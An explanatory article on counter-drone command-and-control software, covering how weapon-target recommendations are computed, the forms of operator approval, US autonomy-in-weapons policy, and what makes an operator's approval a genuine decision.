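# Operator Approval of Weapons Recommended by Counter-Drone Software

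## How counter-drone software recommends a weapon and who must approve it

Counter-drone defence means finding, identifying and stopping small uncrewed aircraft before they reach a target such as an air base, a convoy or a stadium. The core of a modern system is command-and-control (C2) software, which combines data from radars, cameras and radio receivers into one picture of the sky and passes orders to the weapons. Newer versions also recommend which weapon should stop which drone. A human operator then approves or rejects the recommendation, sometimes with only seconds to decide. How much that approval matters depends partly on what the software has already determined when the recommendation appears, and partly on what happens if the operator does nothing.

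An effector is anything that stops a drone. Jammers drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and related devices feed the drone false signals or take over the link. Guns and missiles destroy the drone, interceptor drones ram it or blow up beside it, and lasers burn through it. No effector suits every case. Dominicus, in *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, a paper on the work of a NATO research group, points out that attacking the link does nothing to a drone that flies itself by camera, and that most air-defence missiles cost too much to use routinely on cheap drones. The harm from a mistake also depends on the effector, since a jammer aimed at the wrong object may temporarily knock out a friendly radio link, while a gun or missile may bring down a friendly aircraft.

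### From detection to firing

Suppose a small fixed-wing drone is flying low towards an army base. A radar detects it, or a receiver picks up its radio link if it has one. Detection is often the hardest step. Schmidt and Welsch (2021) explain in *Command and Control*, a chapter from NATO's air power centre, that sensors tend to detect small drones late and have trouble tracking them because the drones reflect little radar energy and fly low among buildings and trees. Dominicus reports that systems pairing radar with cameras can also produce many false alarms, and a bird is enough to trigger one.

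Before the operator presses anything, the software combines successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and assumed identity. It shows the track on the operator's map as a moving symbol with a label.

The next step is to establish what the object is and whose it is. A camera can turn towards the track so that the operator can see the object. Larger aircraft carry transponders that answer an electronic challenge, but only some aircraft are required to carry one, and many small drones have none. The label "hostile" then depends largely on behaviour. Schmidt and Welsch write that, in NATO practice, a force needs to see a clear hostile act or hostile intent, or in the most extreme case only "the absence of friendly behaviour". They add that intent is harder to read when many friendly or neutral drones share the sky. An operator who can confirm or change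 the label does so at this step, which may be the last time the software presents "is this an enemy?" as a separate question.

If several hostile tracks are approaching, the software ranks them by the danger they pose. It then scores the possible combinations of track and effector, such as a gun or jammer, and proposes which effector should engage which track. This proposal is called a weapon-target pairing. The operator sees it as something like a line in a list, with the track, the effector, and the options to accept or reject. Accepting takes one press, which sends the order. The gun then turns and fires, or the jammer transmits, and the sensors show whether the drone has gone down. If it is still coming, the software makes a new proposal.

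A weapon recommendation depends on several earlier judgments that something is there, that it is a drone, that it is hostile, and that it is a higher priority than the next object. An error in any of these can lead to a bad recommendation, and if the display shows only the track and the weapon, the operator cannot tell which judgment was wrong.

In what Dominicus calls first-generation systems, different people handled different steps. A radar operator handed each contact to a camera operator. Either those two or a higher echelon decided whether to intervene, and often another person operated the effector. Dominicus considers this workable for a few days around an event such as a G20 summit, but impossible for guarding a base all year because it takes too many people. The arrangement also meant that two or three people had dealt with a contact before anyone fired, an incidental cross-check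 that is lost when one operator works the whole chain from one screen.

Schmidt and Welsch argue that the more urgent an engagement is, the closer to the shooter commanders must delegate the decision to fire, and that they should set the points of delegation during planning. Many small drones hardly show up on the air picture that higher headquarters use. Approval therefore tends to fall to the person at the console, who may have nobody to consult.

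### The software in use

The US Army's widely used counter-drone command-and-control system is Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2). The American defence company Northrop Grumman builds it, and allies including the Baltic states have adopted it. In October 2024 Northrop announced an addition, the Advanced Battle Manager, which uses FAAD C2's sensor data to recommend the best available weapon for each target and plans around friendly aircraft. A company spokesperson said it generates a plan in under a quarter of a second, according to Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army’s command system for counter-drone defense*. Kenneth Todorov, a Northrop vice-president, spoke of giving service members "more time to save lives with a single click".

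Speed matters because nobody can match weapons to dozens of incoming threats by hand as they approach. At a demonstration that June at Yuma Proving Ground, the Army's desert test range in Arizona, the defending systems faced up to 50 at once. But the quarter-second figure measures how fast the software computes a plan, not whether the plan is right. Northrop also said that it had trained the algorithms on years of live-fire data and tested them successfully at Yuma in the spring and late summer. Breaking Defense reports no figure for how often the plan was right, which an operator would want to know before deciding how closely to check it.

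AiON, a separate Northrop product, goes further because it can evidently take a shot itself as well as recommend one to a person. The company tested it at Yuma in 2025 under a prototype agreement with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Tadjdeh, in *Tackling the Drone Threat with Next-Generation Technology*, an article on Northrop's own website, reports that the test covered both "advanced decision aids" and "full autonomous engagements", and that AiON succeeded in all four engagements, against a mixture of simulated and real targets. She describes no approval step, so it is unclear how many of the four a human authorised. She says operators can manage several sites from any location, so the person who approves a shot may be far from the base and see its sky only on a screen.

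The third product is Lattice, from the defence technology company Anduril. In November 2025 the Army chose it for the Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M) programme, which is meant to give mobile units a common fire-control system against drones. Anduril said, in an announcement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*, that a single operator will be able to manage multiple threats at once, with less work per operator and less time between detection and defeat. The company also reported that, in a seven-day trial at Yuma, Lattice integrated a new sensor and a new effector within hours and then achieved four kills in four live-fire intercepts.

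Both companies' results come from very few shots. A system that stopped only half its targets would still stop all four in about one of every sixteen four-target trials. Kill counts also don't show whether operators can stop a bad recommendation. Testing that requires giving operators some bad recommendations, and neither company's published account mentions any.

The choice of software matters more as the Pentagon standardises, because a design decision about one approve button may soon affect operators across the US forces. In March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work, selected Lattice as its common tactical C2 through an $87 million order, according to Unmanned Airspace's *JIATF-401 USD87M contract is Anduril’s first task order under new enterprise agreement*. Any part of the department can also order AiON without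 a further competition.

### Three forms of approval

Pressing a button can have quite different effects on screens that look alike. Under approval by consent, the system fires only after the operator approves, while under veto supervision it fires unless the operator stops it in time. In batch approval, one action authorises engagements against several tracks.

One console can offer all of these forms of approval with the same map and tracks. For example, a plan might have six lines, four assigning drones to a jammer and two assigning drones to a gun. If each line has its own accept button, the operator gives six separate approvals. A button at the top that accepts the whole list allows batch approval. If a commander has set the jammer to automatic, its four lines might instead show a countdown and a stop button, while the gun's two lines still need the operator's approval.

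Consent and veto supervision lead to different results when the operator hesitates, looks away or fails to understand the situation. Under consent, the drone keeps flying and may hit the base, while under veto supervision the weapon fires and may destroy a friendly drone returning home. Which default is safer depends on the location. Near a front line, where almost everything that approaches is hostile, people can die while the system waits for approval. Over a base at home, with hobbyist and police drones nearby, firing by default looks much worse. The same kinds of equipment have to serve in both places. Vincent (2026) reports in *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* that Bryan Stevens of the FBI told the task force's summit in August 2026 that the drones in a Middle Eastern war and those over New Jersey sometimes share airframes that anyone can buy online.

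Under batch approval, an operator who doubts one line of a six-line plan must either reject the whole plan or find and remove that line, and the other five drones keep coming in the meantime. Accepting everything is the quickest way to stop the five real threats, so the operator may notice the error and still approve it.

### What US policy requires

The governing text in the United States is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a separate judgment for each shot. On a natural reading, an officer who decides in the morning that a gun may fire automatically at drones in one sector until noon has exercised judgment over the use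 of force, even if nobody approves the individual engagements that follow.

The directive's two main categories are semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, cue them to the operator and even time the shot, as long as the operator controls the decision to select them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. This category includes the "operator-supervised" weapon, which acts alone but lets the operator step in. Consent fits the first category fairly well, and veto supervision fits the second. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the two terms, and "human in the loop" in a sales brochure could mean either.

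Whether batch approval counts as operator selection depends on what the batch contains. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or type of target. Approving the six tracks now on the screen with one press would therefore seem to count as operator selection. If one press instead authorises fire at any quadcopter that appears in the next ten minutes, the operator has not selected the targets, and the weapon is autonomous under the directive.

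For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding, but its exceptions closely match counter-drone work. Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment, not people) are exempt when they defend staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A similar exception covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A third covers autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, and it does not require operator supervision. Most jammers would qualify under it. Defending a staffed base against a drone attack closely fits the first exception, so US policy permits veto supervision there without special permission.

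By definition, however, an operator-supervised weapon must let the operator intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon would arguably fail that test if its countdown gave the operator too little time to read the screen and press the stop button. It would then count as autonomous without supervision, and if it were a gun or missile system, it would lose its exemption.

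Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly distinguishing their actions from the system's. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. A weapon could meet all these requirements without showing the operator the evidence behind a particular recommendation. The directive separately calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but it does not say that these personnel include the operator during an engagement. The provision closest to a test of the approval itself is part of the senior review, which exempt weapons skip. In that review, officials must verify before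 fielding that the interface, doctrine and training have been demonstrated to allow for human judgment.

This is hard to reconcile with what a US Army officer told reporters in early 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, of the military's joint counter-drone office, said that department policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement", in a Defense Department article republished as DefenceTalk's *US DoD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021). That sounds as if a person must approve every shot. Pelini spoke under the directive's first edition, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates to November 2012. But that edition also allowed supervised automatic defence of crewed bases and ships, so a loosening of policy between 2021 and 2023 probably does not explain the difference. A likelier explanation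 is that the directive governs what the department may build and field, while rules of engagement govern how a particular unit may use it at a given time. Commanders can therefore require consent for each shot where the directive would allow a veto instead. "At some point" could also cover an officer's earlier decision to switch on the automatic mode.

The directive mentions unintended bias in the AI but not automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to reduce the risk of automation bias. It leaves the content of that training to each state. Allied policies also differ in how they describe the human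 role, with three formulations among Australia's coalition partners, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Schmidt and Welsch wrote in 2021 that the extent to which counter-drone units within NATO could use machine-supported decisions still had to be defined.

### The pending revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum gives no instruction about operator approval, but it calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition fits a supervisor who can veto the system's actions at least as well as it fits an operator who must approve them first.

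A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If that became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard on its own, though the meaning of "appropriate" would be no clearer than before.

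The directive covers weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons, which leaves some doubt about whether it applies to C2 programs like Lattice and FAAD C2 when a company sells them separately from any gun or jammer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The recommendation engine would then have to satisfy the directive itself, whatever effector the customer connected to it.

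The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive had been made public by early October. The department has moved faster on equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September directing officials to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. The memorandum is also meant to cut the time it takes to approve tested software for use on military networks from months to days or weeks. The article mentions no change to what the operator must approve.

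## How the recommendation is calculated and what it leaves out

Air-defence researchers call ranking hostile tracks "threat evaluation" and choosing which effectors to use against them "weapon-target assignment". Both are decades-old problems in operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources. A program can handle them with ordinary arithmetic, though some recent systems use machine learning instead.

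### Scoring the threats

*Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a survey of ground-based air defence, divides danger into capability and intent. Capability is what an aircraft could do, given its weapons, the size of its group and its distance from the defended site. Intent is harder to assess because software has to infer it from speed, heading, altitude and manoeuvres, and Roux and van Vuuren think the result is often very subjective.

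Time to impact combines several of these signs. In its simplest form, it is distance divided by closing speed. A drone 1,500 metres from a fuel depot and flying straight at it at 30 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds, while one 900 metres away at 15 metres per second takes 60. The more distant drone is therefore more urgent, and a rule that always engages the closest drone would choose the wrong one. Closest-first is still among the rules in common use, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025).

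The software then has to combine urgency with the value of whatever the drone threatens. The design in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* scores each aircraft separately against each defended asset, so one aircraft can rank high as a threat to the runway and low as a threat to the barracks. Someone also has to decide how much each factor counts. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) derives these weights by comparing the factors in pairs. In its simulation, a nearby cargo aircraft that intends to attack outranks a distant Su-27 fighter, which seems sensible. But the simulation also has A-10 attack aircraft flying at Mach 2.5, several times faster than a real A-10 can fly, and the method ranks them anyway. A scoring formula doesn't detect implausible inputs unless a designer adds a check for them.

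Some inputs are numbers that people enter. The threat score in Cambridge Pixel's *TEWA*, a commercial product, is based partly on threat levels that users assign.

The most important input, each aircraft's classification, comes from outside the calculation. In Roux and van Vuuren's account, threat evaluation starts with aircraft that another system has already classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown. It ranks them by danger but does not change their classification. A misclassified friendly drone returning to base scores much as an attacker would, because it flies low, heads straight for the base and has a short time to impact.

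### The assignment formula

The standard formula goes back to the 1950s. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $i$ numbers the threats and $j$ the types of effector. $V_i$ is the value at stake, which for a defender means the damage threat $i$ will do if it gets through. One shot from effector $j$ has probability $p_{ij}$ of stopping threat $i$ and probability $1 - p_{ij}$ of failing. The plan assigns $x_{ij}$ shots of type $j$ to threat $i$. The product over $j$ is the probability that every shot at threat $i$ fails. Multiplying it by $V_i$ gives the expected damage from that threat, and summing over $i$ gives the total expected damage. The program chooses the $x_{ij}$, which must be whole numbers, and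 the total shots of each type must not exceed the supply.

In an invented case with two drones, threat A has value 10 and threat B has value 4. The defender has one jammer, which stops A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8, and one interceptor, which stops either with probability 0.9. If the interceptor goes to A and the jammer to B, the expected loss is 10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The reverse pairing gives 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.4, so the software recommends the first.

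That answer depends heavily on the probabilities. If B navigates by camera and needs no radio link, the jammer's actual chance against it is zero, and the first pairing leaves a loss of 5, which is worse than the reverse pairing. The reverse pairing is better whenever the jammer's chance against B is below 0.15.

Multiplying the failure probabilities also assumes that shots fail independently. Suppose the figure of 0.8 means that the jammer always works on 80% of drones and never on the other 20%, which are of a different kind. If two such jammers target one drone, the formula gives it a 4% chance of surviving. The true chance is 20%, because both jammers fail on the same drones.

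More importantly for approval, every factor in the product is at most 1, so an extra shot can never make the total worse. The basic formula therefore never scores holding fire as better than shooting while shots remain and a listed track might get through. Designers can change this by including the cost of each shot. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of the weapons to the expected loss, so the plan includes a shot only if it saves more than it costs. But that cost is for ammunition, and the formula still counts destroying any listed track as a gain.

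### Exact solutions and shortcuts

A program can check every possible plan for two drones and two effectors, but the number of plans grows quickly. If each of ten different effectors can engage any one of ten drones or stay idle, there are about 26 billion plans, and with twenty of each there are more than 10²⁶. The problem is NP-complete, so the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with its size. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their methods solved cases of up to 80 of each, and came close to the best answer for 200 of each within a few seconds.

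Computing time is now less of an obstacle than older papers suggest. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports an exact method that runs on a laptop, scales to 10,000 targets and weapons, and solves in seconds problems that used to take hours. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) replaces the curves in the formula with straight-line segments and solves a case with 14 targets and 65 weapons in about 0.185 seconds, also on a laptop. Northrop's advertised quarter of a second is therefore not remarkable in itself. A recommended plan can still leave some targets likely to escape. In Norkin's example, only one scarce type of weapon had any real effect on three of the targets, and under the plan each of those three had a 64% to 80% chance of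 escaping.

The problem is harder when the defender fires, sees what survives and fires again while the drones keep moving. Many programs then use heuristics, which usually give a good answer but don't guarantee the best one. The simplest takes the threats in order of priority and gives each the best effector still available. This can go badly wrong. If the jammer in the example instead stopped A with probability 0.85 and B with only 0.2, the rule would give A the interceptor, because 0.9 beats 0.85, and leave B to the jammer, for an expected loss of 4.2. Considering both drones together would reverse the pairing and reduce the expected loss to 1.9. A better heuristic, the maximum marginal return rule, repeatedly picks the assignment that reduces the expected loss most. Others imitate evolution or the behaviour of swarms, improving a population of plans by trial and error.

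Very simple rules can also work well. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible is the best plan when the interceptors are identical, the threats are identical and everything launches at once. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, study repeated rounds with a fixed number of shots in each. Even spreading is again optimal if all the threats are equally hard to stop. If some are harder to stop than others, but the number of shots per round keeps pace with the number of threats, even spreading takes at most a fixed number of rounds longer than the best possible policy. Chen and colleagues recommend even spreading when nobody knows how hard each threat is to stop.

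They also find that the preferred rule depends on the goal. A defender who must stop every drone by a deadline should allocate shots differently from one who wants to waste as few of them as possible. An operator who approves a plan therefore also accepts the goal its designer chose.

### Learned methods

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in a simulator. Palmas built one in which 50 explosive drones attack three zones of different value and four effectors defend them. Ten times per simulated second, the simulator updates the attack and the agent can pick a drone for each effector. The agent loses points only when a drone hits a zone, and the loss equals the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. After 80 million training steps, Palmas compared the agent with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks. Average damage was 52.14% under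 the rule and 40.70% under the agent, a reduction of about 22%. The agent kept its effectors locked onto targets 66.81% of the time, compared with 53.29% under the rule.

Some of that advantage may come from better information. The hand-written rule scores a drone by its explosive power, its distance from the zones, and the zones' size and value. It does not use the drone's speed or heading, or the direction the effectors are pointing. The agent receives the direction and readiness of every effector, and each drone's recent positions, from which it can work out motion. Palmas did not test the agent against an exact solver or against a rule that used the same data.

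The simulation's sensors correctly recognise a medium explosive charge only 40% of the time and a large one 70% of the time, and the agent learned to perform well despite these errors. But every simulated drone is hostile. The agent never lost points for shooting down a friendly one, so training gave it no incentive to hold fire. Palmas intends the agent to advise a human, who approves or changes its recommendations, but no human took part in the test.

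Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, instead solved the assignment problem with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. It is a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Their program sends the model the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels and asset priorities as text and prompts it for a list that matches each interceptor to a target. The program checks the format of the reply, retries if the list is malformed, and switches to a conventional solver after repeated failures. In a simulation with ten interceptors, ten targets and three defended assets, each query took one to two seconds and the interceptors stopped every target.

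This is weak evidence that the language model added anything, since the conventional methods did about as well in the same scenario, where the targets flew without manoeuvring. As published, the procedure also starts from a conventional solver's assignment and has the model keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. A program that returned the same list every time might have scored just as well.

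Autenrieb and Ostermann argue that the model's reasoning makes its assignments easier to interpret, but the explanation in their example reply does not match the assignments. It describes interceptors 4 and 8 as reassigned, while the list above it is identical to the previous assignment in the example prompt. An operator who read only the explanation would approve a change that the plan did not contain. A stronger model would probably make fewer such errors, but it would still receive each target's threat level as a given number, so it would have no more basis than the standard formula for checking whether a target was hostile.

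Learned methods have also reached field exercises. *Strategic Enhancement of C-UAS through Advanced Human-Computer Collaborative Command and Control Mechanism* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese system in which one learned model generates plans, a second assesses them, and a conventional optimiser distributes the tasks among the effectors. A commander chooses among the plans. The system stopped all 17 drones in three tests. One plan changed during the swarm test, and in another test the commander intervened manually and made a second decision. Zhao and colleagues don't explain what prompted either change, so readers can't tell what the human had noticed that the software had missed. They also describe no friendly aircraft in the exercises.

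### If the target might be friendly

The calculation for the original two drones changes if A may be friendly, with probability $q$. A friendly drone does no damage if it gets through, but shooting it down counts as a loss, assumed here to be 20 if the interceptor destroys it and 5 if the jammer brings it down, perhaps because a jammed drone can land and fly again. With the interceptor on A, the expected loss is (1 − q) × 1 for the hostile case, plus q × 0.9 × 20 for the friendly case, plus 0.8 for drone B, which comes to 1.8 + 17q. With the jammer on A, it is 4(1 − q) + q × 0.6 × 5 + 0.4, or 4.4 − q. The defender can also leave A alone and use both effectors on B.

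| Plan | Expected loss | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor on A, jammer on B | 1.8 + 17q | 1.8 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Jammer on A, interceptor on B | 4.4 − q | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Both on B, A left alone | 10.08 − 10q | 10.08 | 7.08 | 3.08 |

The first two plans are equally good when q is about 0.14. Above that, the software recommends the wrong pairing. An operator therefore has good reason to reject the recommendation once the chance that A is friendly passes about one in seven, even though A is then still about six times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. The best plan is to change the weapon until q reaches about 0.63, and to leave A alone above that.

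The threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If destroying A with the interceptor carries a penalty of 100 instead of 20, because A might have people aboard, the pairing changes at a q of about 0.03. A label that is right 95% of the time is then not accurate enough to justify the software's first choice.

Identity is one of several things that can overturn the recommendation. The gap between the original pairings is 2.6, so any harm that the formula omits will reverse the choice if its expected size is greater than that. For example, wreckage might fall on a crowded road, or a helicopter might be crossing behind the drone in the line of fire. The helicopter isn't a target, so the formula, which sums over threats, doesn't include it.

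The basic formula also leaves out the need to save ammunition for later attacks. Using the interceptor now reduces the expected loss from 8, the best the jammer can do alone, to 1.8, a saving of 6.2. Suppose a drone worth 20 may follow in a second wave and only the interceptor can stop it, again with probability 0.9. Keeping the interceptor back is better if the chance of that second wave is above about 34%, but the formula uses it at once. Even Chen and colleagues' model of repeated rounds can't keep a reserve for drones that haven't appeared, because it starts with a fixed set of threats and requires the defender to use every available shot in each round.

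An operator is likely to add more by questioning the inputs than by reworking the pairings, because a solver given correct values and probabilities will almost always match ten effectors to ten drones better than a person can in the time available. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) gives some idea of how much the inputs matter. In its simulations, one method of assigning defending drones to attackers neutralised 99.9% of the attack with perfect sensing and 85.6% with imperfect sensing. The program assigns nothing to an attacker until its probability of detection passes a threshold.

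### What a better formula could include

All these considerations can be expressed mathematically in the formula, as the example did for identity. Researchers have extended the formula in many ways. *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016) uses three objectives at once. Norkin shows how to set a minimum probability of stopping each threat, and how to plan against several possible attacks by weighting each one by its likelihood. The difficulty is in finding the numbers for these calculations, and it varies from case to case.

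Other aircraft are fairly easy to include in the calculation if they broadcast their position or appear on radar. The program can rule out any shot whose path passes too close to them, and Northrop's planner already works around friendly aircraft. The calculation omits any aircraft that neither broadcasts its position nor appears on the sensors.

A program can use maps to account for some of what lies beneath the target. It can penalize engagements that would drop wreckage on housing or a fuel store, and rank engagements over open ground higher. However, maps show what is normally there and may not show a football crowd or a convoy that parked ten minutes ago. A camera could supply some of that information if a designer connected it to the planner.

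Planning for later waves requires a forecast of what the enemy will do next. Norkin's method treats the probabilities of the different attacks as known, but someone has to estimate them, and an enemy who learns how the defender holds back reserves can plan attacks accordingly. An intelligence officer's warning that a second wave hit two neighbouring bases that morning may be the best estimate available, but it improves the plan only if someone enters it into the software or the operator acts on it.

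Identity is the hardest case. The formula includes q, and a classifier trained on sensor data can estimate it. But if both sides fly the same commercial airframe and the friendly drone has no transponder, the sensor data may look the same either way. Training data can also introduce errors. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) includes attacks on non-hostile objects among the hazards it traces to training data in a ship-defence scenario. The information that would settle a drone's identity may be in a neighbouring unit's flight plan, or in a radio call from a pilot who has lost the link to his drone. If the flight plan reached the software in time, q might drop almost to 0 or rise almost to 1. Much of this gap therefore lies in the connections between units, and better data links could narrow it.

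The operator may lack the same information. Operators can help identify a target only if they have a source that the software doesn't, such as a radio, a view of the sky or a memory of the morning briefing. An operator in a distant control room who sees only the software's tracks has little information beyond the data that produced the recommendation.

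## When an approval is a decision

An operator's knowledge of something the software lacks data on matters only if it can change whether the operator accepts the recommendation. An operator can read a list of friendly flights but press accept because they trust the software, and the log will look the same as if they had decided based on the list.

An approval is a deliberate decision if it meets four conditions. The operator has evidence about the engagement besides the recommendation, enough time to use that evidence, and a workable alternative to accepting, such as a different effector or holding fire. The fourth condition is responsiveness, without which an approval is a rubber stamp. It means that the operator would have answered differently if the evidence had been different.

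Suppose a base paints orange bands on its own drones, and a camera shows an approaching drone with no bands. One operator approves the shot but would have held fire if the image had shown orange bands. Another sees the same image but would have approved whatever it showed. The drone is hostile, so both answers are correct, but only the operator who was looking for orange made a decision. A deliberate decision can also be wrong, for example if the enemy has copied the bands. Deliberateness is therefore different from effectiveness, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses by how far human oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

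Evidence, time and an alternative make responsiveness possible but don't guarantee it. The alternative may also not be a real one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. On a counter-drone console, a reject button would be a pseudo-option if the software kept recommending the same pairing until the operator accepted it. Holding fire would be close to one if commanders investigated every drone that got through but never a mistaken shot.

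Responsiveness adapts an idea of the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control* (2021) takes these conditions as a starting point for system design. "Tracking" requires the human and machine together to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand it and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. Tracking applies to the whole system, so a gun that locks when it receives a friendly transponder signal tracks a good reason to hold fire even if its operator approves everything.

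Two other lists of conditions overlap with these four and usefully add to them. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study that catalogues 28 air-defence systems, want operators to understand the situation, how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, and to be able to scrutinise its choices and abort. Sterz and colleagues require power over the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator who knows that the software often mistakes large birds for drones will know when to check the camera, but may be too tired to check it at the end of a 14-hour shift. An auditor can assess much of this from the console, the training records and the shift rota. Responsiveness is harder to assess because it concerns what the operator would have done in a situation that didn't occur.

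### Hard cases

An experienced operator who sees a track in a familiar attack dive and approves within two seconds, without considering any alternative, may still be making a decision. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein found evidence that fire commanders compared two or more options side by side in less than 12% of cases. In over 80%, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually suits it. According to an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the commanders had about 20 years' experience, made about 80% of their decisions in less than a minute, and told the researchers that they had never made any decisions.

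Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and it meets the responsiveness condition because the commander would have recognised a different kind of fire, and acted differently, if the smoke had looked different. A drone operator's approval meets the condition in the same way only if the operator recognises something in the evidence. If what the operator recognises is the red "hostile" symbol the software put on the track, the operator is responding to the software. An operator who learned the job a few months ago also has far fewer remembered cases to match, and the commanders' decisions, though quick, may have taken much longer than two seconds.

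An operator who always agrees with software that is always right is harder to classify. Suppose the software labels 500 tracks, half as targets and half as harmless, and gets them all right. Two operators agree with it every time, so their records are identical, but one checked the camera for each track and would have caught a mistake, while the other never looked. This difference wouldn't matter if everyone knew the software could never be wrong, but 500 correct answers are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as about 0.6%.

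Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure of how much a human contributes to such outcomes:

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Y$ is the software's label and $Z$ is whether the weapon engages. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, or how uncertain the outcome is, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The measure is 0 if the label determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the label. Both operators in the example score 0. The measure suits Douer and Meyer's purpose of estimating the human's average causal contribution, but it can't identify judgment, because an operator who contradicted the same labels at random 5% of the time would score about 0.29.

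Some operators check carefully that a drone is hostile and then accept whatever weapon the software proposes. A single press approves both, but these operators have made a decision only about the target. This does little harm if the choice is between two similar jammers. In the earlier example of a drone that might be friendly, however, switching from the interceptor to the jammer was the best response over a wide range of probabilities, and an operator who thinks only about the target would miss that option. This would not count as a failure under the US directive, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target.

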